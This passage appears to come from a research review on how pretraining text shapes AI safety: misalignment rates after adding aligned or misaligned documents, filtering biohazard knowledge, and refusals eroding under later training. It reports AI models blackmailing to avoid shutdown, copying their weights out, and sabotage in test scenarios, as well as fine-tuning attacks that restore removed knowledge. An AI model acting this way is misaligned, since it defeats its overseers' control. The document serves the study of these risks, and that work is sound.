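Suppose half of the AIs in the pretraining text are treacherous, and that treacherous AIs take the misaligned action 80% of the time while the others take it 10% of the time. The model predicts the misaligned action 45% of the time. If only one AI in ten is treacherous, this drops to 17%, even though the model has learned just as much about treachery.

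One commenter on a draft by Tice and colleagues argued that the real danger comes from an agent's own reasoning, not from imitation. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough agent could work out that taking control is useful, whatever its training text said about AIs. The experiments below test only whether models imitate, and most of them use models too weak to test this argument.

### Four models with different text about AI

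Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed in what their text said about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text.
- **Filtered:** the same text without most pages about AI.
- **Misaligned text added:** ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose the harmful option.
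- **Aligned text added:** ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs face similar choices and behave well.

The filter used a list of terms. Some, such as "OpenAI" or the name of a film villain, were enough to remove a page, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating pages that had passed. They accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. Since "transformer" was on the list, the filter may well have removed pages about electrical equipment.

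The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text in both stages. They were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries, and often explained why the AI had rejected the other option.

Tice and colleagues wrote these documents to match part of their test. Of the 4,174 two-choice scenarios, 2,671 come from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and each of these scenarios has almost 3,000 matching documents on each side. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents. In one scenario, the AI discovers that it could copy its parameters to an outside server, and can either do so or report the vulnerability. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, first as a base model and then after identical SFT and DPO, with a prompt describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

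| Text about AI | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The two base models trained on less or better text about AI did better than the others, as the hypothesis predicts. Aligned text had by far the largest effect and was equally strong on the textbook questions. Misaligned text raised the rate by six points on the questions it matched and had no effect on the others.

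The filtered model was trained on very little text about how AIs behave, yet it chose the misaligned action well under half the time, so it wasn't choosing at random. It may have applied what it learned about people, who generally disapprove of deceiving an employer. Or the aligned answers may just sound more like human writing. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but if the first is right, ordinary text about people supplies some harmlessness, which text about AI then partly undoes.

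Filtering has a drawback that this test wouldn't detect. Another commenter on the draft pointed out that models also learn from text about AI which AI actions people consider bad. A model without that text might not recognise, for instance, that it is cheating on a task. Tice and colleagues say they don't expect to recommend such filtering, and adding aligned text worked much better. Doing both brought the base model's rate down to 4% on each set of questions, little better than adding aligned text alone.

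### The model that improved after bad examples

After post-training, the model trained on aligned text still did far better than the unfiltered one, at 9% against 34%. Strangely, the model trained on misaligned text, which had been the worst base model, ended up at 21%, better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. It also did better than the unfiltered model with every other prompt the researchers tried.

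Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Li and colleagues' models trained on 4chan posts, described in the previous section, responded to later treatment in a similar way. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the misalignment rate dropped sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

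The timing of the misaligned text seems to matter. In two further models, the researchers added it only near the end of base training, and both stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. In the December 2025 draft, Tice and colleagues had used misaligned documents only in midtraining, with the same result. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 60% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 46% for the unfiltered model. Misaligned text thus seems to have helped only when it appeared throughout pretraining, and the evidence for that benefit comes from a single training run.

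### Adding the text late

The late versions also matter because a developer who can add aligned text at the end doesn't need to pretrain a model again. Tice and colleagues tried two, one with synthetic documents only in midtraining and the other with them in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Each used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount in the original models. The next table gives misalignment rates on the article questions. The prompts told the base models that they were AIs and the post-trained models that they were AI assistants.

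| When the researchers added the text | Aligned text, base | Aligned text, post-trained | Misaligned text, base | Misaligned text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 12% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 67% | 47% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 14% | 74% | 48% |

For comparison, the unfiltered model scored 45% as a base model and 41% after post-training. Text added late had a stronger effect on the base models, presumably because they had seen it most recently. After post-training, aligned text worked best when it had been included throughout, but only slightly better than when it came last. The advantage could come from starting early or from having about ten times as much synthetic text, since the experiment changed both together.

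Adding far less text, late in training, therefore gives most of the benefit. In tests during midtraining, most models reached roughly their final rates early, so even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary.

Adding aligned text throughout training lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, while adding it late lowered the average to 47%. Most of the four-point loss came from two tests, one of science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning, where scores fell by 11 points each. The content of the documents probably didn't cause the loss, because adding misaligned text throughout training lowered the average almost as much, to 46%. Differences of two or three points may also be within the normal variation between training runs, which Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to measure.

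### Dividing the credit between two stages

These models allow a calculation that is rarely possible with real systems, because it needs four matching versions of a model, with and without aligned text, each before and after post-training. The table gives their misalignment rates on the article questions, using the closest prompts available. A minus sign means a change made the model choose the misaligned action less often.

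| | Before post-training | After post-training | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% | −3.7 points |
| Aligned text added | 9.2% | 12.4% | +3.2 points |
| Effect of aligned text | −35.5 points | −28.6 points | |

Going from the worst base model in the table to the finished model with aligned text lowers the rate by 32.3 points. There are two ways to divide that improvement:

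aligned text first: −35.5 + 3.2 = −32.3

post-training first: −3.7 − 28.6 = −32.3

If aligned text is counted first, it gets more than all of the credit, because adding post-training made things slightly worse. If post-training is counted first, it gets 3.7 points and aligned text gets the rest. Neither order is the correct one. The Shapley value, a common compromise from game theory, averages the two and gives about 32 points to aligned text and a quarter of a point to post-training. But that average describes neither model, since post-training helped the model trained without the aligned text and slightly harmed the one trained with it.

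Post-training's two effects are also small compared with the measurement error. Each rate has a standard error of one to two points across different wordings of the questions. The effect of aligned text is much larger than this error in either order.

The post-trained unfiltered model's score also depends on the prompt. It scores 33.5% instead of 41.0% with the prompt about a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Using the lower score would credit post-training with 11.2 points, but some of those might come from the prompt, because Tice and colleagues didn't give it to the base models.

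The larger effect came from documents that the researchers added on purpose, and ordinary text about AI made the base model worse, so this result doesn't show that pretraining supplies nearly all of a normal model's harmlessness. The choice of measure matters just as much. Qi and colleagues compared base and chat models by counting harmful answers to harmful requests, and found that post-training made a very large difference.

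### A weak baseline

Post-training may look so unimportant here because its safety examples mostly covered different harms from the test. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch is why the model given aligned text got slightly worse.

The paper's comparison with models from other companies and institutes suggests that ordinary training can do much better than its unfiltered model did. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the model trained on aligned text. Olmo 3 7B scored 13.3%, far below the unfiltered model's 33.5%, though the two shared much of their post-training data. Both Olmo models are more capable than the paper's models and had more training of several kinds, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Still, a developer evidently doesn't need millions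 of documents about virtuous AIs to get a low score on this test.

### How far the lesson carries

A low misalignment score may also be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems, because the approved answer is usually obvious. When Tice and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer as a good assistant, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time, and when they asked it to answer as a misaligned AI, it did so 99% of the time. They present this as a check that the questions measure what they should, and it does support that. Models that they fine-tuned on harmful advice also scored much worse, regardless of their pretraining text. But a model could still pass by learning that AIs in this kind of scenario pick the responsible-sounding option, which is roughly what the synthetic documents teach.

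The textbook questions were supposed to rule that out because they had no matching documents, and the improvement on them was just as large. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on many of the same themes, so the textbook set is a test of new questions more than of new situations.

On a personality questionnaire, which is less like the training documents, the base model trained with aligned text scored lower than the unfiltered one in manipulativeness and psychopathy. Other traits, such as agreeableness, hardly differed, and post-training removed most of the differences.

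Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on fiction. They used classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the matched documents. The model trained on stories about the invented being had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model when the prompt told it that it was that being. But the researchers had also filtered the rest of its training text, which lowers the rate on its own.

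One commenter on the draft concluded that much of the main result probably comes from the similarity between the documents and the questions. Tice and colleagues replied that the stories contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of the AI's behavior as those documents, because so much of a story is scenery and plot. Both explanations could be right. Testing documents that describe the AI's behavior just as densely, but in unrelated situations, would help show how much each contributes.

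In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs under a charter with seven rules. The midtraining documents covered all seven rules, but the later fine-tuning examples required only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without these documents. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. So midtraining documents can teach behaviour that fine-tuning doesn't cover, but they seem to work better when they include examples of it, as Tice and colleagues' documents do.

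OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the hardest test for the hypothesis. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, using aligned documents for one version and misaligned documents for another. It then trained both versions, and a third without such documents, to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

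On the original multiple-choice questions, aligned documents helped and misaligned ones hurt, though both effects were weaker than in the smaller models. In most of the chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document scored similarly to each other, and as well as or better than the model trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

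Stories of treacherous AIs did not make the chat scores worse, as they should have if models imitated the AIs they read about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model. That would also fit the strange improvement in the small model that trained on misaligned text throughout. But the reasoning training may have hidden an earlier effect of imitation.

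### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, a value that developers rarely train for, which makes it easier to see where a change came from. They wrote roughly 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports, in which concern for animals leads to good results in fields such as agriculture. The documents never tell the reader to care about animals. For comparison, they wrote question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gives compassionate advice.

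They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set and tested both with 26 questions about situations that affect animals. Another model judged whether the answers met criteria such as considering an animal's capacity for pain. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%.

The gap is weaker evidence for documents than it looks, because the copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the copy trained on pairs from only 0.19 million. The documents were longer, and training on the pairs counted only the assistant's words. The advantage also didn't last. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

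Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues' effects survived far more post-training. They suspect that the order of training matters, because they gave the documents to a model that had already been instruction-trained, while Tice and colleagues gave them to a base model. The amount of synthetic text also differed between the two studies by a factor of about a thousand.

Another of their experiments tests the hypothesis more directly. They trained the Llama base model separately on two sets of 5,400 documents. The first set said that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for animals, while the second praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. The model trained on the first set gave noticeably more compassionate answers, so a model seems to learn more about how to behave from text about AIs than from text that recommends the same values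 in general. Ordinary instruction training greatly reduced the compassion scores in this experiment too.

Compassion for animals also carried over to people, whom the documents never mentioned. On 15 questions about human welfare and related subjects, models trained on the animal documents did better than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after instruction training. But the animal documents didn't significantly change scores for power-seeking, accepting correction or resisting jailbreaks.

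### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic reports better results with fiction than Tice and colleagues had. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tried to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, a model managing a company's email discovers that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair.

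Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model therefore fell back on its pretraining when it had to act as an agent, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story might do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name.

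To change how the model predicted AIs would behave, researchers had a language model write stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not written to resemble the tests. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger set that also included documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these techniques in all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5.

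It isn't clear why stories worked here and not for Tice and colleagues. Claude is much more capable than the model they used, and may be better at generalising from one situation to a very different one. Many of Anthropic's stories also narrate the AI's reasoning and feelings, for example as it sets a boundary or deals with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

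They also tested post-training aimed at the same kind of harm as the documents, which Tice and colleagues' experiment lacks. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two similar tests, fell from 22% to about 1%. The starting models and tests were different, so this doesn't show that post-training works better than stories. But it suggests that post-training would have accounted for more than a quarter of a point in the calculation above if its examples had covered the relevant kind of harm.

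## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

The methods described so far mostly try to reduce a model's tendency to do harm. A developer can also try to make the model unable to do harm. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is of little use for causing harm, even after someone removes its refusals.

The tests with the Safety Gap Toolkit showed that ordinary safety post-training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that developers have great difficulty removing it afterwards. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text may be easier.

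### Filtering out one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They built a two-stage filter to remove material on biological hazards.

The first stage is a text search that takes little computation. It looks for 6,178 specialised terms, which a language model extracted from research papers that experts had selected. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selects which of the rest to remove. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

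The researchers compared a model trained on unfiltered text with two main filtered versions. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter worked the same way in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed only 5.0%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens.

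The word list removes a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter probably removed many ordinary medical pages.

### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions cover harmless facts related to biological hazards. Each question has four options, and guessing scores 25% on average. But always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. The researchers therefore showed three other models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right.

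They also used a version that gives the model only the question, without listing the options, and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. The table gives accuracy on both versions and the average over four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Pretraining text | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options not shown | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
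| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Since guessing scores 25%, a fairer measure of the effect is

share of knowledge removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25%)

With the answer options hidden, the strong filter removed all of the measurable knowledge and the weak filter removed 84% of it. With the options shown, the strong filter removed only 42% and the weak filter 50%. Some of what remains may be skill at eliminating implausible options, which no filter would remove.

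Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the lower scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

The general scores hardly changed, but accuracy on legitimate questions did change in *Beyond Safe Data*'s invented world of drugs, where the same facts were both harmful and useful. Much of the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio comes from specialised papers, which a filter can remove while leaving most of what a general test covers. However, a doctor or virologist might notice losses that these four tests would not detect.

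The unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once their models could answer about half of the original questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similarly sized model with far more training, scored 64.6% with the answer options shown, compared with 43.0% for their unfiltered model. A filter that lowers a weak model's score to near chance might leave a stronger model's score well above chance.

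### Teaching the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the subject its developers filtered out of its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models would resist this by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about biological hazards. The models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model.

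According to the same paper, earlier post-training safeguards rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of such training. Casper and colleagues put the figure at several hundred steps for the best independently tested methods. The filtered models withstood far more steps than either estimate.

Further training on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, also left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Elasticity would predict this difference, because circuit breaking leaves the pretrained knowledge in place, while a filtered model has no such knowledge to recover.

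The 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the text the models had already trained on. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later wrote that it is unclear whether obtaining the data is a real obstacle.

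O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false claims, then added the results to midtraining. This slightly slowed the models' learning of the real material on one version of the test, but it often raised their scores on the other tests. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the models guess.

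### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of research papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

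In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* argued that this weakness mattered less than it might seem, because anyone with a search tool could look up the information without a model. The paper's first author has since changed position, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) that the argument relied too much on what chatbots could do in mid-2025. O'Brien can program, yet still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, an agent could help people use dangerous information in ways they couldn't by reading it themselves. O'Brien now worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a sufficient safeguard for open-weight models.

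Filtering could still make a model less helpful with dangerous tasks when it has access to search. Human experts search for information in their own field more effectively than other people do, and the same may be true of models. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly by comparing large models with and without the relevant knowledge on complex tasks where both can search.

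### Ability and willingness

Filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining data doesn't teach a model to refuse requests about it, so the model may try to help and get the facts wrong. In the SafeLM experiments, removing harmful pages without taking other measures even made the model less safe.

O'Brien and colleagues think this result and their own can both be right. A fact such as the answer to a WMDP-Bio question appears in a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't state it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise information, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. They suspect that training on bad examples helps only with behaviours of this kind.

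To check this, O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from the SafeLM project, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They warn against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

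If removing dangerous knowledge doesn't make a model refuse requests for it, a developer might still want to train the model to refuse. That could be difficult if the model has to understand a subject to recognise requests about it. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only individual tokens, such as a few medical words in an article about farming.

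They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. That would also explain why the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

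### Whether filtering works in larger models

A more capable model may be able to work out what its developers removed. When O'Brien and colleagues announced their results, one commenter argued that a model with enough knowledge of chemistry and physics could derive dangerous instructions from general principles, especially if the user described the goal without naming it. Preventing this would require removing the general knowledge too, or weakening the model's reasoning. Another commenter thought that a model couldn't be very intelligent if filtering its training data could so easily keep it ignorant.

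WMDP-Bio can't show whether a model could derive facts removed from its training data, because it only measures whether the model knows them. The first commenter conceded that language models might never be able to do this, since they had so far been poor at anything resembling innovation, but that argument is much less reassuring about today's models.

Rathi and Radford's results seem to point the other way. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a loss of computing power:

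slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Removing medical documents from the training data left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Removing medical tokens instead left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores on other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

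Filtering also withstood retraining better than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In the largest models, regaining the lost medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage for document filtering, though the two studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery.

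The trend holds up to 1.8 billion parameters but may not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few supplied in the prompt. The commenters' objection concerns models far larger than any in this experiment, so the objection and the experiment's results could both be right. O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't keep working as models improve.

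### What developers have disclosed

Several large developers say they filter hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or what difference it made. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, attributes the secrecy to competition and concern over copyright.

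Developers have reported mixed results. Casper and colleagues write that OpenAI's own tests found that filtering gpt-oss's pretraining data was ineffective. They can't say why, because developers often don't document how much data they removed. Anthropic pretrained matched pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and O'Brien describes the results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

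An Anthropic employee said the company doesn't rely on filtering pretraining data to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant text had a fairly small effect, the employee explained, and removing enough to make a real difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. The employee gave no scores and didn't describe the filter, so outsiders can't tell whether a better one would have changed the outcome.

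The largest model with a published figure is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, while trying to preserve general programming skill. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81% and a version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

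The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than its predecessor. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak". Hacking may be unusually hard to separate from ordinary programming, so the results don't show that filtering stops working at this size. Moonshot also changed the reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from pretraining.

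### Open problems for open-weight models

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern filtering training data. Current evidence suggests that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on niche topics or on tendencies such as toxicity. Researchers don't yet know how well it can limit knowledge that is both dangerous and useful, as in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same expertise.

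Most filters also target English text, while large models train on many languages and often on images. Larger models that learn from fewer examples may need more thorough filters. It is unclear when a model can acquire a dangerous ability from text that any reasonable filter would accept. Researchers could test this version of the commenters' objection.

A model can still use hazardous information that it finds or receives after pretraining. Circuit breaking helps prevent this only until someone trains the model further, and Casper and colleagues know of no defence that withstands both further training and access to hazardous information. To their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

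## How well safety learned in pretraining survives later training

If developers filter dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data, someone has to teach the model the missing facts before it can provide them. A model that knows how to do harm but refuses can start complying after a much smaller change. Developers who add safety text to pretraining hope the resulting restraint will be harder to remove than restraint learned in post-training. Results so far depend heavily on how the model is changed.

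### Training on mathematics problems

Researchers usually test whether safety survives benign fine-tuning by training the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems with no harmful content. *Safety Pretraining* reports that after this training, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the ordinary model and 23.0% against SafeLM. The rate for SafeLM was 8.3% with SafeBeam, a decoding method that uses the model's warning tags.

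The paper calls SafeLM's increase during maths training "marginal", which is fair only for the SafeBeam result. With ordinary decoding, SafeLM's rate rose by 22 points and the ordinary model's by 37. In all three cases, the final rate was only three to six points below the rate before any post-training. Maths training seems to have undone most of the safety that post-training added, leaving roughly what pretraining had supplied. The comparison with the base models is loose because they had to continue harmful texts, while the later versions had to answer requests.

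Sam and colleagues varied when the safety text first appeared in pretraining and found that timing had its clearest effect after maths training. With SafeBeam, the safest model was the one that had trained on this text from the start, while with ordinary decoding it was the one that started about 20% of the way through pretraining. The paper is inconsistent about which model came close to the 20% model, since one passage groups it with the model that started at 0% and another with the one that started at 60%.

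*Can Native Safety Travel?* repeated the maths test on the released version of SafeLM and got a very different result. SafeLM's attack success rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, while the rate for SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size with the same post-training, rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. Both studies averaged over the same four sets of harmful requests. The fine-tuning settings or the way the researchers generated replies could explain the difference between the two studies' results, but nobody has checked.

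In both studies, SafeLM stayed safer than an ordinary model, but the models in the newer study were less evenly matched. SafeLM scored 26.6% on a four-option test of general knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, and SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. A model with such a low score may also fail to write harmful answers that a judge would count. This is less of a concern in *Safety Pretraining*, where the two models had similar benchmark scores.

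Tice and colleagues tested a different kind of safety, the tendency to choose the approved action in scenarios about AI. After post-training, they trained their models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed about the same, and the researchers report no sign of elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

For most of these models, that is weak evidence against elasticity, because post-training had changed their rates by only a few points, so there was little to undo. The model trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AIs is a better test, because post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to 27%. Its rate didn't climb back. But the new training data included multiple-choice questions in the same general format as the test, which may have preserved the models' way of answering them better than training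 on maths problems preserves refusals.

### Preference training and the last stretch of pretraining

Refusals can also weaken during ordinary post-training, when a stage that rewards helpfulness comes after the stage that taught the model to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested whether the text at the end of pretraining affects how much of its tendency to refuse a model loses in this way.

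One experiment started with six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy then trained on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about norms and AI governance, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or safety text. The safety text described harmful scenarios, gave unsafe draft answers, and criticised or revised the drafts. All six copies then had the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from a general-purpose dataset.

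The main measure is how much refusal DPO removes:

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

After SFT, the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the copy trained on general web pages refused 89.5%. The two were also about equally capable. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate then fell.

| Harmful requests from | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
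|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The copy trained on safety text refused slightly fewer harmful requests at first but more by the end, about 64% compared with 57% for the copy trained on web text. The same happened when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on greatest-common-divisor problems. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. In Pythia, a different model family, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy.

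The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web pages. The copy that saw the safety text last lost an average of 21 points under DPO. The copy that saw it first lost 36 points, which was no better than training on web text alone. This is compatible with Sam and colleagues' results on timing, because all their models that received safety text kept receiving it until the end of pretraining.

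Lu and colleagues argue that the protection depends on what the text contains. The writing about norms had more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave little consistent protection, so the model wasn't simply memorising refusals. But the copy trained on synthetic educational text did almost as well as the safety copy, and their refusal rates after DPO didn't differ significantly. Educational text has no obvious connection to refusing, so some other property of the text may also matter. The researchers found no mechanism. DPO changed the parameters of the web and safety copies by almost exactly the same amount, and the refusal direction didn't clearly separate the two copies.

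The safety copy kept more of its tendency to refuse, which isn't quite the same as being less harmful. It also refused more harmless borderline requests, and the two copies' replies differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a separate classifier. The Pythia copies, by contrast, refused borderline requests equally often.

The effect also shrank when the same 500 million tokens came later. The protection was 9.1 points for the model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, which is within the variation between runs, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The safety text made up 1% of the training data for the first model but only about 0.01% for the last. Keeping it at 1% would take about 40 billion tokens, less than half of what Olmo 3 used in midtraining. A large developer could do this, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would return.

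The safety text in this experiment made the refusals learned in SFT last longer, but it didn't make the model refuse more right after SFT. Both stages therefore contributed to the refusals that remained.

### Removing the refusal direction

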